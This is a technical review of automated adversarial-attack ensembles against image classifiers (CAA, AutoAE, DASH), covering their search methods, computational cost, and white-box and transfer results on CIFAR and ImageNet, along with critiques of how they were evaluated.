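$$s(x) = A_3\big(A_2(A_1(x;\, \epsilon_1, t_1);\, \epsilon_2, t_2);\, \epsilon_3, t_3\big)$$

In CAA, the innermost attack runs first, on the clean image, and each later attack starts from the altered image produced by the previous one. ILA instead passes on a direction and starts again from the clean image.

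The stages' changes can add up to more than the budget allows. Suppose no pixel may change by more than 8. The first attack raises a pixel from 100 to 106, and the second raises it by another 5. The total change is 11, so CAA cuts it to 8 and the pixel ends at 108. If the second attack had lowered the pixel by 5, the total change would have been 1 and CAA would not have corrected it. Mao and colleagues call this correction re-projection and apply it between stages. When the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of each pixel's change, re-projection shrinks every pixel's change by the same factor.

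One of the candidate attacks, the identity operation, does nothing. Including it lets a three-slot policy represent only one or two attacks, so the search can return a shorter sequence if extra stages don't help.

### The candidates and the score

When the budget caps each pixel's change, the search can choose among six attacks and the identity operation. Four of the attacks are FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. The fifth, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately towards each of nine wrong labels, trying to raise that label's score above the correct one's. The sixth, SPSA, works without the classifier's gradients. It runs the classifier on the image with a small random pattern added, and again with the same pattern subtracted, then estimates the slope of the loss from the difference between the two outputs.

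CAA scores a policy on a set of images by

$$L(s) = -\sum_{x} \left[F(s(x)) \neq y\right] + \alpha \sum_{i} t_i$$

Here $F(s(x))$ is the label the model gives the attacked image, and the bracket is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower scores are better. The first term lowers the score when the attack succeeds, and the second raises it as the number of steps grows.

Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10e-4, which is 0.001 if read literally. A policy that fools 2,000 images in 200 steps then scores −1,999.8, and one that fools 2,001 images in 600 steps gets a better score, −2,000.4. The penalty on steps therefore does little more than break ties. The policies they report are shorter than one would expect from such a small penalty, so their program may have applied the weight to a percentage instead of a count. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via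 Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, object that the best weight is hard to determine and that the user also has to fix the policy's length in advance.

The formula also undercounts the gradient evaluations in the MultiTargeted attack. It counts 50 steps as 50 evaluations, but with nine target labels they require 450. Mao and colleagues report the full number in their results, so the undercount affects which policies the search favours but not the published comparison.

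### Searching 90 million sequences

The search allows eight values for each budget and eight for each number of steps. With a budget of 8/255, the values run from 1/255 to 8/255, and most attacks can take 25, 50, 75 and so on up to 200 steps. Seven operations therefore give $8 \times 8 \times 7 = 448$ settings per stage, and three stages give

$$448^3 = 89{,}915{,}392$$

possible policies. Many of these are duplicates, because FGSM always takes one step and the identity operation ignores both settings. That leaves 329 distinct settings per stage and about 36 million policies, which is still far too many to test.

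Mao and colleagues use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with two or more goals:

1. It draws 20 random policies and runs each on the search images.
2. It ranks them by success and cost. A policy that breaks 50% of images in 200 steps dominates one that breaks 49% in 300, because it is better on both counts. Neither dominates the other if the longer policy breaks 51%.
3. It makes ten new policies by recombining good ones and changing some of their settings at random. For example, the first stage of one parent might join the last two stages of another.
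4. It keeps the best of the old and new policies and repeats the process for 40 generations.

The final choice is the policy with the lowest $L$. In total, the search tests $20 + 40 \times 10 = 420$ policies, or about one in every 200,000.

For CIFAR-10, each of those tests used 4,000 images from the training set, and the whole search took three GPU-days. The policy it found reduced the model's robust accuracy to 49.18%. Bayesian optimisation reached 50.02% and reinforcement learning 51.44%, each in five GPU-days, while the best of 100 random policies reached 52.09% in eight hours. The best single attack in the pool, MultiTargeted, reached 50.12% alone, so reinforcement learning and random search both did worse than that one attack.

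### White-box results

The best policy for CIFAR-10 runs the MultiTargeted attack for 50 steps, runs it again for 25, and ends with 125 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The policy needs 450 + 225 + 125 = 800 gradient evaluations per image, and each stage uses the full perturbation budget of 8/255. The table compares it with the best single attack, an ensemble that runs several attacks separately, and AutoAttack. The accuracy figures cover 10,000 test images and three networks trained to resist attack, each by a different method.

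| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 900 | 50.12 | 52.01 | 41.85 |
| Ensemble | 800 | 49.58 | 51.51 | 41.56 |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25 | 51.28 | 41.44 |
| CAA | 800 | 49.18 | 51.19 | 40.87 |

CAA reduces accuracy on these networks and four others by 0.07 to 0.68 percentage points more than AutoAttack does. Its main advantage is that it uses about a sixth as many gradient evaluations. The actual reduction in computation may be smaller, because AutoAttack skips images it has already attacked successfully.

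If an average candidate needed about 800 gradient evaluations per image, searching through 420 candidates on 4,000 images took about 1.3 billion evaluations. Each later test on 10,000 images saves about 40 million compared with AutoAttack, so a tester would have to use the policy on roughly 33 models to make up for the search. Running a new search for every model would take much more computation than it saves.

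The differences are larger on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, a network with standard adversarial training kept 40.03% accuracy under AutoAttack and 38.30% under CAA. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks on larger images with more classes produce more varied results, which leaves more for a search to exploit. They describe a test set of 1,000 images, but some of their ImageNet figures, such as 38.21%, can't come from a single run on that many images.

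CAA also does slightly better than PGD when the attack must produce one particular wrong label. Against the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD succeeded on 10.29% of images and CAA on 10.45%. The search left out the MultiTargeted attack in this test because that attack doesn't work with a chosen label.

#### Longer policies

Mao and colleagues repeated the search with policies of one, two, three, five and seven stages, and longer policies were stronger. Extra computation can't explain the improvement from one stage to two. The best one-stage policy was 100 steps of the MultiTargeted attack, which takes 900 gradient evaluations. The best two-stage policy combined 50 MultiTargeted steps with 100 steps using the Carlini-Wagner loss, which takes 550.

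They attribute the gain to variety. In their experience, following MI-FGSM with PGD adds little because both optimize the same loss in nearly the same way, whereas adding a margin loss gives the cascade a different way to succeed. This is plausible, but variety also helps an ensemble of separate attacks, so it doesn't explain why the second attack should start from the first one's image.

#### Attacks without a pixel limit

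The most dramatic result comes from unrestricted attacks, which may change an image by any amount as long as people would still recognise it. The test used photographs of birds and bicycles, and two of the top defences from a public contest. CAA could choose from 17 kinds of image corruption, a combined shift and rotation, and SPSA. Both defences stayed at least 99.5% accurate under each type of attack alone, but CAA reduced one to 7.9% and the other to 4.0%. One successful policy applied artificial fog twice and then ran SPSA for 100 steps.

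Nothing caps the total change here, so a chain of three attacks can alter an image more than any of them could alone. The collapse shows that a defence can withstand several attacks individually and still fail against their combination. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of a bigger change. For example, applying fog twice makes it thicker, and applying it once at higher strength might have done some of the same damage.

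The example that Mao and colleagues use to introduce their method has the same problem. The model starts at 90% accuracy. The better of two attacks reduces this to 65%, running the two separately reduces it to 56%, and applying a shift and rotation followed by FGSM reduces it to 30%. The chained images have undergone both kinds of change, whereas each image from the separate runs has undergone only one.

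### One policy, several outputs

In the version published in 2021, Mao and colleagues explain that the identity operation can skip any stage of a three-stage policy, which creates shorter sub-policies. They pool the results of all the sub-policies and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it.

A three-stage sequence has seven such sub-policies: each attack alone, each pair in order, and the full sequence. The evaluation script, *test_attacker.py*, runs five of them. After the first attack, it runs each later attack twice, once on the clean image and once on the previous stage's output. It leaves out the two pairs that end with the third attack.

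So the script combines a relay cascade with an ensemble of the same attacks run separately, which makes it hard to tell how much the relay contributes to the white-box results. CAA beat the ensemble by 0.40 points on the network with standard adversarial training, but it may have had five attempts at each image while the ensemble had three. The extra runs also raise the number of gradient evaluations per image from the published 800 to 450 + 2 × 225 + 2 × 125 = 1,150, using the same count of nine targets.

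Pooling is harmless when a tester can see the model's answers, but in a transfer attack it means submitting several versions of each image to the target.

### Transfer between adversarially trained models

Mao and colleagues adapted the search to transfer attacks by using the surrogate's gradients to build a policy's images and the target's accuracy on those images as the policy's score. They tested six surrogate-target pairs drawn from ResNet-50, VGG16 and Inception v3, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and reported the target's robust accuracy.

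| Surrogate → target | Best single attack | Ensemble | CAA | CAA's lead over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → VGG16 | 64.75 | 63.93 | 63.85 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 67.34 | 66.05 | 66.21 | −0.16 |
| VGG16 → ResNet-50 | 67.21 | 65.23 | 64.98 | 0.25 |
| VGG16 → Inception v3 | 63.42 | 61.33 | 60.81 | 0.52 |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 65.29 | 64.98 | 64.38 | 0.60 |
| Inception v3 → VGG16 | 59.82 | 58.54 | 58.32 | 0.22 |
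| Mean | 64.64 | 63.34 | 63.09 | 0.25 |

On average, CAA lowers the target's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than the best single attack. An ensemble, which runs several attacks separately, already achieves 1.3 of those points, so CAA adds about 0.25. For the pair ResNet-50 → Inception v3, the ensemble is stronger than CAA.

Mao and colleagues emphasise the results with VGG16 as the surrogate, where they report a 3% drop in the target's accuracy. In the table, the drops are 2.2 and 2.6 points relative to the best single attack, and 0.25 and 0.52 points relative to the ensemble. A drop of 0.25 points is about 25 images in a test set of 10,000, few enough that sampling error matters.

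Even the best of these attacks is much weaker than one with white-box access. CAA reduced an adversarially trained VGG16's accuracy to about 42% when it could use that network's own gradients, but only to 58.3% when it transferred images from Inception v3. This 16-point gap is similar to the one Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, and more than 60 times CAA's average lead over the ensemble.

### The policies that transferred best

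The best policies for transfer look quite different from the white-box winner:

| Surrogate → target | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → VGG16 | FGSM, 3/255 | Momentum, 125 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | FGSM, 2/255 | Momentum, 75 steps | Momentum, 75 steps |
| VGG16 → ResNet-50 | FGSM, 2/255 | Identity | Momentum, 100 steps |
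| VGG16 → Inception v3 | FGSM, 3/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 25 steps | Momentum, 125 steps |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | FGSM, 3/255 | Momentum, 100 steps | Momentum, 125 steps |
| Inception v3 → VGG16 | FGSM, 3/255 | Momentum, 100 steps | Momentum, 100 steps |

All six begin with one small FGSM step, and nine of the twelve later slots hold a momentum attack. Every later attack has the full budget of 8/255. The MultiTargeted attack, which came first in the white-box policy, doesn't appear.

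Mao and colleagues explain that strong attacks may transfer badly, and that the search picked FGSM and MI-FGSM because they transfer better. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues partly supports this, since FGSM and MI-FGSM both transferred better than I-FGSM. But that benchmark used ordinary networks and gave FGSM the whole budget. In the sequences found by the search, FGSM uses at most three-eighths of the budget, and 100 to 225 more steps follow it. The later attacks mainly determine the finished image, so FGSM's own transfer rate can't be the whole explanation.

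The small step might instead work as a starting point. Suppose FGSM raises a pixel by 3, and the next attack can move it by up to 8 from there. The pixel could then end up anywhere from −5 to +11 relative to the clean image. Re-projection cuts the top of that range to +8, so the pixel can still rise by the full budget but can fall by only 5. The first step therefore biases the finished image towards the gradient at the clean image, which may transfer better than gradients computed further away. This bias arises only if each stage measures its budget from the image it receives, as the formula for a policy implies. A second full-budget attack could remove the bias, though, and five of the six policies include one.

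The momentum attack in this pool also differs from the standard one. Mao and colleagues update the running sum by

$$g_{t+1} = 0.25\, g_t + 0.75\, \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

so the latest gradient dominates. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients are +6 and then −2 millionths. The standard rule with $\mu = 1$ would keep raising the pixel. Under this rule, the sum goes from 4.5 to $0.25 \times 4.5 - 0.75 \times 2 = -0.375$, and the pixel falls, as it would under I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked at about $\mu = 1$, so a single momentum attack with the usual setting might have been a stronger rival in the first column of results.

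The search also required every attack except FGSM to run for at least 25 steps, whereas transfer studies often run MI-FGSM for ten. FGSM may appear so consistently partly because it was the only short attack available.

#### What the order contributes

The policy for VGG16 → ResNet-50 comes closest to isolating the effect of the first step. Its middle slot is empty, so it consists of FGSM at 2/255 followed by one momentum attack of 100 steps. That momentum attack was also a candidate for best single attack. If Mao and colleagues chose the best single attack by its score on the target, no single attack their search found brought ResNet-50's accuracy below 67.21%. With the FGSM step in front, accuracy was 64.98%.

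A drop of 2.2 points is large for a change of 2/255 in the starting point, and pooling could explain some of it. If Mao and colleagues pooled the outputs, they ran the momentum attack from both the clean image and the FGSM image, and counted a success if either version fooled the target. Two attempts that fail on different images succeed more often together than either does alone, even if neither starting point is better.

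The published evidence doesn't settle whether Mao and colleagues pooled outputs in the transfer test. They describe pooling as part of their general procedure and write that the search process for transfer was otherwise unchanged, which suggests that they did. In *test_attacker.py*, the lines for testing transfer are disabled, and they contain a switch that would make the script either pool the outputs of several stages or submit one image to the target. The ensemble column raises a similar doubt, because choosing the successful image from several requires the target's answers unless the attacker uses the surrogate to choose.

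Mao and colleagues don't report a direct test of order, which would run the same attacks with the same budgets in every possible sequence and submit only the final image. Their policies suggest that a good sequence starts with a weak attack for transfer and a strong one in the white-box setting, but the two sets of policies contain different attacks, so order isn't the only difference between them.

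Three of the six policies also run the same momentum attack twice, though Mao and colleagues themselves say that similar attacks add little to each other. The second run may benefit from starting with an empty running sum, since CAA passes on only an image. One of the three is the policy for ResNet-50 → Inception v3, where the ensemble did better.

### Was the target unseen?

The transfer search scored every candidate policy on the target. If it used the same numbers as the white-box search, it tested 420 policies on 4,000 images each, or 1.68 million queries to the target before the real test began. An attacker who can make that many queries isn't limited to transfer and could use the target's outputs to improve each image directly.

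Mao and colleagues used different images for searching and testing, so they didn't inflate the results by choosing a policy on the test images. But they chose the policy for one particular target. If all three methods used the target in the same way, the comparison between columns may still be fair, but none of the figures would show what an attacker without queries would achieve.

They could have run a cleaner test with the models they already had. For the pair ResNet-50 → VGG16, they could have searched with Inception v3 in VGG16's place and sent images to VGG16 only at the end. It would take even less work to try the policy listed for ResNet-50 → Inception v3 on VGG16. The six policies are similar enough that much of the gain might remain, but the gain over an ensemble is so small that losing even a little would matter.

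The surrogate and target were also similar, since both were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue that transfer studies often give the attacker information that a real attacker might lack, including the target's training data and number of classes. They found that this inflates transfer scores. Most of the ILA experiments give the attacker both, as does CAA's transfer test, which also gives the attacker the target's answers.

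### Transferring a policy instead of an image

Mao and colleagues use "transfer" in a second sense, which applies to policies rather than images. A policy transfers if the same list of attacks works well on a new model when the attacker can use that model's gradients. This is a white-box attack in which only the list is reused.

They tested this by taking the policy found for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and running it on three other architectures and three other datasets: CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). All six networks were adversarially trained. The last column gives the results of a new search for each case.

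| Model or dataset | AutoAttack | Reused policy | Reused policy's lead over AutoAttack | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41 | 42.22 | 0.19 | 42.13 |
| DenseNet | 50.27 | 49.90 | 0.37 | 49.90 |
| Inception | 48.12 | 47.67 | 0.45 | 47.61 |
| SVHN | 56.36 | 55.91 | 0.45 | 55.74 |
| MNIST | 88.61 | 88.32 | 0.29 | 88.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84 | 17.59 | 0.25 | 17.54 |

The reused policy was stronger than AutoAttack in all six cases, by an average of 0.33 points. A new search added only another 0.08 points on average. For DenseNet, the new search used more GPU-days but returned the same policy.

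This is better evidence for CAA than the transfer of images, because the reused policy was not adapted to the new models. It also makes the search easier to justify, since a tester can search once and use the result many times.

The reason may be that the policies all rely on the same strong attack. All six new searches chose the MultiTargeted attack for the first stage, and five chose it again for the second. The exception was MNIST, where the search chose SPSA for the second stage and the MultiTargeted attack again for the third. If an attack is strong nearly everywhere, a policy built around it should be too, whether or not the search has found a clever sequence.

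Mao and colleagues conclude that CAA doesn't overfit to a dataset or architecture, but warn that a policy may not carry over to a different kind of defence. In their main CIFAR-10 results, however, the reused policy lowered all seven defences' accuracy more than AutoAttack did, and searching separately for each defence lowered accuracy by only about another 0.1 points on average.

### Searches that don't pass on an image

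If handing on the image is what makes CAA strong, a search over separate attacks should do worse. Liu and colleagues built such a search, AutoAE. It starts with an empty list $E$ and repeatedly adds the attack $A$ and number of steps $t$ that give the largest gain in success per step:

$$\frac{Q(E + (A, t)) - Q(E)}{t}$$

$Q$ is the share of images that at least one attack on the list breaks. Suppose one candidate would break another 30% of the images in 50 steps, and a second would break another 40% in 100 steps. The first gains 0.6 percentage points per step and the second 0.4, so AutoAE adds the first. It then recalculates the gains, because the first attack has already broken some of the images that the second would break.

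This rule guarantees that the finished list reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any list could reach in the same number of steps. The proof depends on each attack starting from the clean image. An attack can then only add to the others' successes, and it adds less as the list grows. A relay cascade lacks this property because each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so an early attack can make a later one better or worse.

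Liu and colleagues used two older CIFAR-10 models to build AutoAE, which has one list of attacks for limits on the change to each pixel and another for limits on the change's overall length. They then applied the lists unchanged to 45 defences. AutoAE matched or beat both AutoAttack and the available CAA results in all but one case, even though CAA had searched for a separate policy for each defence. AutoAE's search also took about half as many GPU-hours as CAA's.

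On nine CIFAR-10 defences with results for both methods at a budget of 8/255, AutoAE lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 points more than CAA did, or about three images in 10,000. It did worse than CAA on only one defence, by two images. On this evidence, AutoAE is hardly a stronger attack, but CAA gained no visible advantage from passing images between stages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing images, because the two methods choose from different pools of attacks and CAA's script also runs its attacks separately.

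Another search suggests the choice of candidate attacks matters more than how they are connected. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, also search for a sequence, but each attack runs independently and the sequence returns the first success. They choose each new attack by how well it performs on images that the earlier ones failed to break. To save time, they first try candidates on a small sample and keep only the most promising quarter for larger tests, whereas CAA ran every candidate on its full set of search images.

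Their search can also change the loss function and modify the network used to compute gradients, for example by removing a layer that hides useful gradients from the attacker. On ten of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Those gains come from fitting the attack to a particular defence, which requires access to the defended model's code. An attacker who can't see the target model would have to guess its defence or learn about it through queries.

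## Learning a weighted mixture at every stage: DASH

A search like CAA's has to choose exactly one attack for each slot. *DASH* (Differentiable Attack Search; Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) is a relay cascade that instead runs every candidate attack on the same image at each stage. It averages their outputs using learned weights and passes the result to the next stage. The paper was presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

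### How a stage blends its attacks

Let $x^{j,i}$ be the image that attack $i$ makes from the input to stage $j$. With $M$ attacks, the stage's output is

$$\mathcal{A}_j(x^{j-1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_{j,i}\, x^{j,i}, \qquad w_{j,i} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{j,i}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{\alpha_{j,k}}}$$

Training sets the scores $\alpha_{j,i}$. The fraction, called a softmax, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. A chain of $N$ stages starts from the clean image and feeds each output into the next stage:

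$$x_a = \mathcal{A}_N(\cdots \mathcal{A}_2(\mathcal{A}_1(x)))$$

Suppose a pixel starts at 100, and a stage contains MI-FGSM, PGD and FGSM with scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. The exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If MI-FGSM raises the pixel to 107, PGD lowers it to 95 and FGSM lowers it to 93, the output is

$$0.5 \times 107 + 0.3 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 93 = 100.6$$

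Each attack moved the pixel by at least 5, but the blend moves it by only 0.6. In the next stage, all three attacks start from 100.6. If all three now raise the pixel, by 7, 6 and 7, the same weights give a blended value of 107.3.

Cancellation also affects whole images. Averaging two perpendicular perturbations of equal length gives one about 0.71 times as long, and averaging ten mutually perpendicular ones gives one about 0.32 times as long. Mądry and colleagues found angles close to 90° between the perturbations from PGD runs with different starting points, so a blend may be much weaker than the attacks in it. Averaging keeps what the perturbations have in common, which might help transfer if their differences are accidents of the path each attack took. But all the attacks use the same surrogate, so what they have in common can also include that surrogate's quirks.

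The pool includes an operation called None, which returns the stage's input unchanged. Mixing it in reduces how much the stage changes the image, whereas CAA's identity operation skips a stage entirely. If None has a weight of 0.4, the other attacks share the remaining 0.6, and the stage makes 60% of the change they would have made without None.

### A budget based on appearance

DASH has no fixed limit on how far the finished image may move from the original. Its loss includes a penalty for looking different:

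$$L = \lambda_{\text{asr}}\, f_y(x_a) + \lambda_{\text{ssim}}\,\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x_a)\big)$$

Here $f_y(x_a)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images, and identical images score 1:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}$$

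The means $\mu$ measure brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{12}$ measures how closely the two patterns of light and dark match. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by a number close to zero.

SSIM and a pixel limit can rank the same changes very differently. The examples here leave out SSIM's two constants. In a smooth patch with a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, raising every pixel by 8 leaves the pattern intact and gives an SSIM of 0.997. Adding 8 to half the pixels and subtracting 8 from the rest, in a pattern unrelated to the patch, keeps the mean the same but raises the variance to 164, so SSIM falls to $200/264$, or 0.76. In a strongly textured patch with a variance of 2,500, the same noise gives 0.99. All three changes use a budget of exactly 8/255.

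A success rate at an average SSIM of 0.94 therefore has no equivalent at a fixed $\epsilon$. Nafi and colleagues point out that an attack can't clip an image to a chosen SSIM as it can clip a pixel. They train the weights using an SSIM threshold, but this doesn't guarantee that each finished image stays above that threshold.

The loss also rewards lowering the correct-label probability further after the label has changed. With the paper's settings, $\lambda_{\text{asr}} = 1.3$ and $\lambda_{\text{ssim}} = 1$, an image with a correct-label probability of 0.05 and an SSIM of 0.94 has a loss of 0.125. If the probability drops to 0.01 and the SSIM to 0.92, the loss improves to 0.093, even though the classifier was probably already wrong.

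### Ten attacks and 33 weights

The pool holds ten attacks. Eight are FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and related attacks, with a budget of 7/255. The other two are the original Carlini-Wagner attack and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which both look for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. Adding None gives each stage 11 options, so a three-stage chain has $3 \times 11 = 33$ scores to learn.

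Training repeats four steps:

1. It draws a batch of images.
2. It runs the whole chain on them.
3. It computes the loss.
4. It adjusts all 33 scores by gradient descent.

After training, each model has one set of weights, so every image attacked through that model gets the same mixture. Nafi and colleagues train the weights for 100 epochs using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, which is roughly the size of Adam's steps.

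CAA's genetic algorithm uses only the score of each complete policy, whereas DASH's gradient gives a direction for every weight at once. But DASH has fewer options to choose from, because the attacks' budgets and step counts are fixed and softmax never gives an attack a weight of exactly zero. If each epoch makes a single update, as in the published algorithm, a score can move by only about 1 over all of training. The ratio between two weights can then change by a factor of about $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is enough to favor some attacks but hardly enough to reduce the mixture to one.

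The gradient is also less informative for the early stages. Most of the attacks step along the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has zero slope everywhere except at zero. The update therefore treats the steps of those attacks in later stages as fixed additions and does not account for how a different early mixture would change their direction.

On one CIFAR-100 network, the Carlini-Wagner attack started with a large weight and lost much of it during training. Nafi and colleagues attribute this to their setting of $\kappa = 0$, which makes the attack stop strengthening the misclassification once a wrong label scores highest. DASH's loss still decreases as the correct label's probability falls, so training moves weight to attacks that keep lowering that probability.

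### What it costs

An attacker who uses a mixture has to run every attack at every stage, including those with tiny weights. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes 100 steps, PGD and I-FGSM take ten each, and FGSM takes one. Together, these four need 121 gradient evaluations per stage, or 363 for three stages. The other six attacks add to that, so the total may be close to the 800 that CAA's white-box policy needs.

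The amount of computation needed for training is harder to determine. The code repository, siege-research's *DASH*, gives a training command with batches of 64 images but no running time. At one batch per epoch, training would attack only 6,400 images, compared with the 1.68 million in CAA's search. If an epoch means a full pass through CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, as it usually does, the total would be 5 million. The repository includes trained weights for seven networks, so a tester can skip training for those networks.

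### Results with white-box access

Nafi and colleagues tested DASH on seven networks that had received adversarial training. They ran each test with no further defence and with four defences that alter the image before classification: JPEG compression, a smoothing method, a network that cleans images, and a combination of filters. The table gives success rates on one CIFAR-10 network. SSIM is on a scale from 0 to 100. AdvAD and DiffAttack are attacks designed to look natural. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. AdvAD treats the attack itself as a diffusion process and doesn't need such a network.

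| Attack | No further defence | JPEG compression | Mean of all five conditions | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.90 | 70.21 | 76.36 | 95.25 |
| AutoAttack | 77.93 | 77.54 | 70.53 | 86.83 |
| DiffAttack | 82.50 | 82.40 | 82.38 | 80.12 |
| AdvAD | 67.40 | 68.40 | 62.70 | 82.64 |
| DASH | 98.93 | 98.83 | 98.71 | 92.91 |

Against the network alone, the Carlini-Wagner attack did as well as DASH and had a higher SSIM. DASH did better when something altered the image afterwards, because an image that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to push back across it. A higher $\kappa$ would probably have helped the Carlini-Wagner attack. Nafi and colleagues say they tuned this attack carefully, but they report using $\kappa = 0$.

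These numbers can't be compared with results at a budget of 8/255. In Mao and colleagues' tests at that budget, AutoAttack left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 49.25% accuracy, so about 51% of the labels were wrong. Here AutoAttack succeeded 77.9% of the time against a more recent network, which suggests it had a larger budget. The test images were a random sample, so unless Nafi and colleagues removed those the network already mislabelled, the success rates also include errors that no attack caused.

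### Transfer to other networks

The transfer test used four adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks. Two are wide residual networks of the same design, WRN-28-10, which differ in how their makers trained them. The third is a deeper WRN-34-10, and the fourth is XCiT-M12, a transformer. Each served in turn as the surrogate. The supplement to *DASH* gives these average success rates on the other three networks:

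| Surrogate | DASH | AdvAD | DiffAttack | AutoAttack | PI-FGSM++ | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (first) | 79.95 | 70.29 | 68.86 | 64.12 | 59.66 | 53.44 |
| WRN-28-10 (second) | 82.79 | 70.54 | 69.19 | 63.38 | 60.40 | 53.96 |
| WRN-34-10 | 63.14 | 63.70 | 60.48 | 54.81 | 50.00 | 44.17 |
| XCiT-M12 | 75.64 | 62.67 | 63.96 | 55.47 | 56.80 | 43.72 |

DASH led by roughly ten points or more with three of the surrogates, but was slightly behind AdvAD with WRN-34-10. According to the supplement, however, DASH had the highest average for every model.

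Some of DASH's lead comes from the two WRN-28-10 networks, which share a design. DASH's images transferred between them 89.6% of the time in one direction and 94.5% in the other, while images from the three residual networks fooled the transformer, XCiT-M12, between 62.8% and 73.2% of the time. If transfers between the two WRN-28-10s are excluded, DASH's lead over AdvAD is smaller but still clear. It falls from about ten points to seven with the first as the surrogate, and from twelve to eight with the second. DASH's lead with XCiT-M12 as the surrogate doesn't depend on a shared design.

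The success rates are probably averages over the same five conditions as the white-box tests, since the supplement's figures for attacks on the surrogate itself match the white-box averages. If so, they depend both on fooling an unseen network and on surviving JPEG compression or a filter, and DASH is particularly good at surviving these changes.

The choice of baselines also limits what the test can show. Only PI-FGSM++, which spreads its changes over patches of the image, was designed mainly for transfer. The test leaves out ILA, CAA and any attack on several surrogates at once. DASH may well beat those too, but beating AdvAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't establish that.

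#### Reusing the weights

Another set of experiments reuses only the weights, much as Mao and colleagues reused a policy, and gives the attacker white-box access to the new network. Because of this access, the success rates are high, between about 96% and 100% across the seven networks.

The mixture weights seem to adapt very little to the network they were learned on. Attacks on one CIFAR-10 network succeeded 97.20% of the time with weights learned on that network. All six other sets of weights did better, reaching up to 99.90%, at a slightly lower SSIM. On the ImageNet network, weights learned on CIFAR-100 succeeded 99.55% of the time, compared with 96.98% for weights learned on the network itself, again with slightly lower SSIM. A tester could probably use one good mixture everywhere, so the computation needed for training matters less. But these results seem to weaken Nafi and colleagues'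 claim that DASH adjusts its mixture to the target model.

#### Mixing attacks that use queries

DASH can also combine attacks that need only the target's outputs. In the supplement, a mixture of four such attacks on CIFAR-10 raised the average success rate against ResNet-18 from 60.5% for the best single attack to 62.5%. Against a vision transformer, it raised the rate from 70.96% to 71.11%, a gain smaller than the variation between test sets. The mixture runs all four attacks at every stage, so it needs more queries than any one of them alone. Learning the weights by gradient descent also requires gradients from some model, and an attacker with only query access can't get them from the target.

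### Chaining, mixing or a looser budget?

Nafi and colleagues varied the number of attack stages against a CIFAR-100 network, with white-box access. The table also reports LPIPS, a second measure of appearance, which is the distance between two images in a neural network's features. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Stages | Success, no further defence | Mean success, five conditions | SSIM | LPIPS |
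|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.85 | 51.88 | 98.48 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 100.00 | 99.49 | 94.59 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 100.00 | 99.77 | 94.43 | 0.0139 |
| 4 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 93.22 | 0.0190 |
| 5 | 100.00 | 99.98 | 92.92 | 0.0209 |

They say the jump at the second stage occurs because chaining helps the attack escape poor local optima, which are images that no small step improves but that are far from the best available. But the second stage also changes the image much more. LPIPS more than quadruples, and SSIM drops by almost four points.

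In the pixel example, the pixel ended at 107.3, having moved by more than the 7 that each attack was allowed. The published algorithm has no step like CAA's re-projection. If each attack's 7/255 limit applies relative to the image it receives, two stages can move a pixel by 14 and three by 21. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no pixel limit even within one stage.

A looser budget probably doesn't fully explain DASH's higher success rate. On the same network, the Carlini-Wagner attack alone had a mean success rate of 84.14% at an SSIM of 94.38, while two stages of DASH reached 99.49% at a slightly better SSIM. This is the fairest comparison in the published results, although it again used the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that stops at the boundary.

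Mixing attacks in a single stage, without chaining, averaged 51.88%, far below the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, even though the mixture included that attack. Some of the shortfall must come from the smaller change to the image, which one would expect when perturbations partly cancel.

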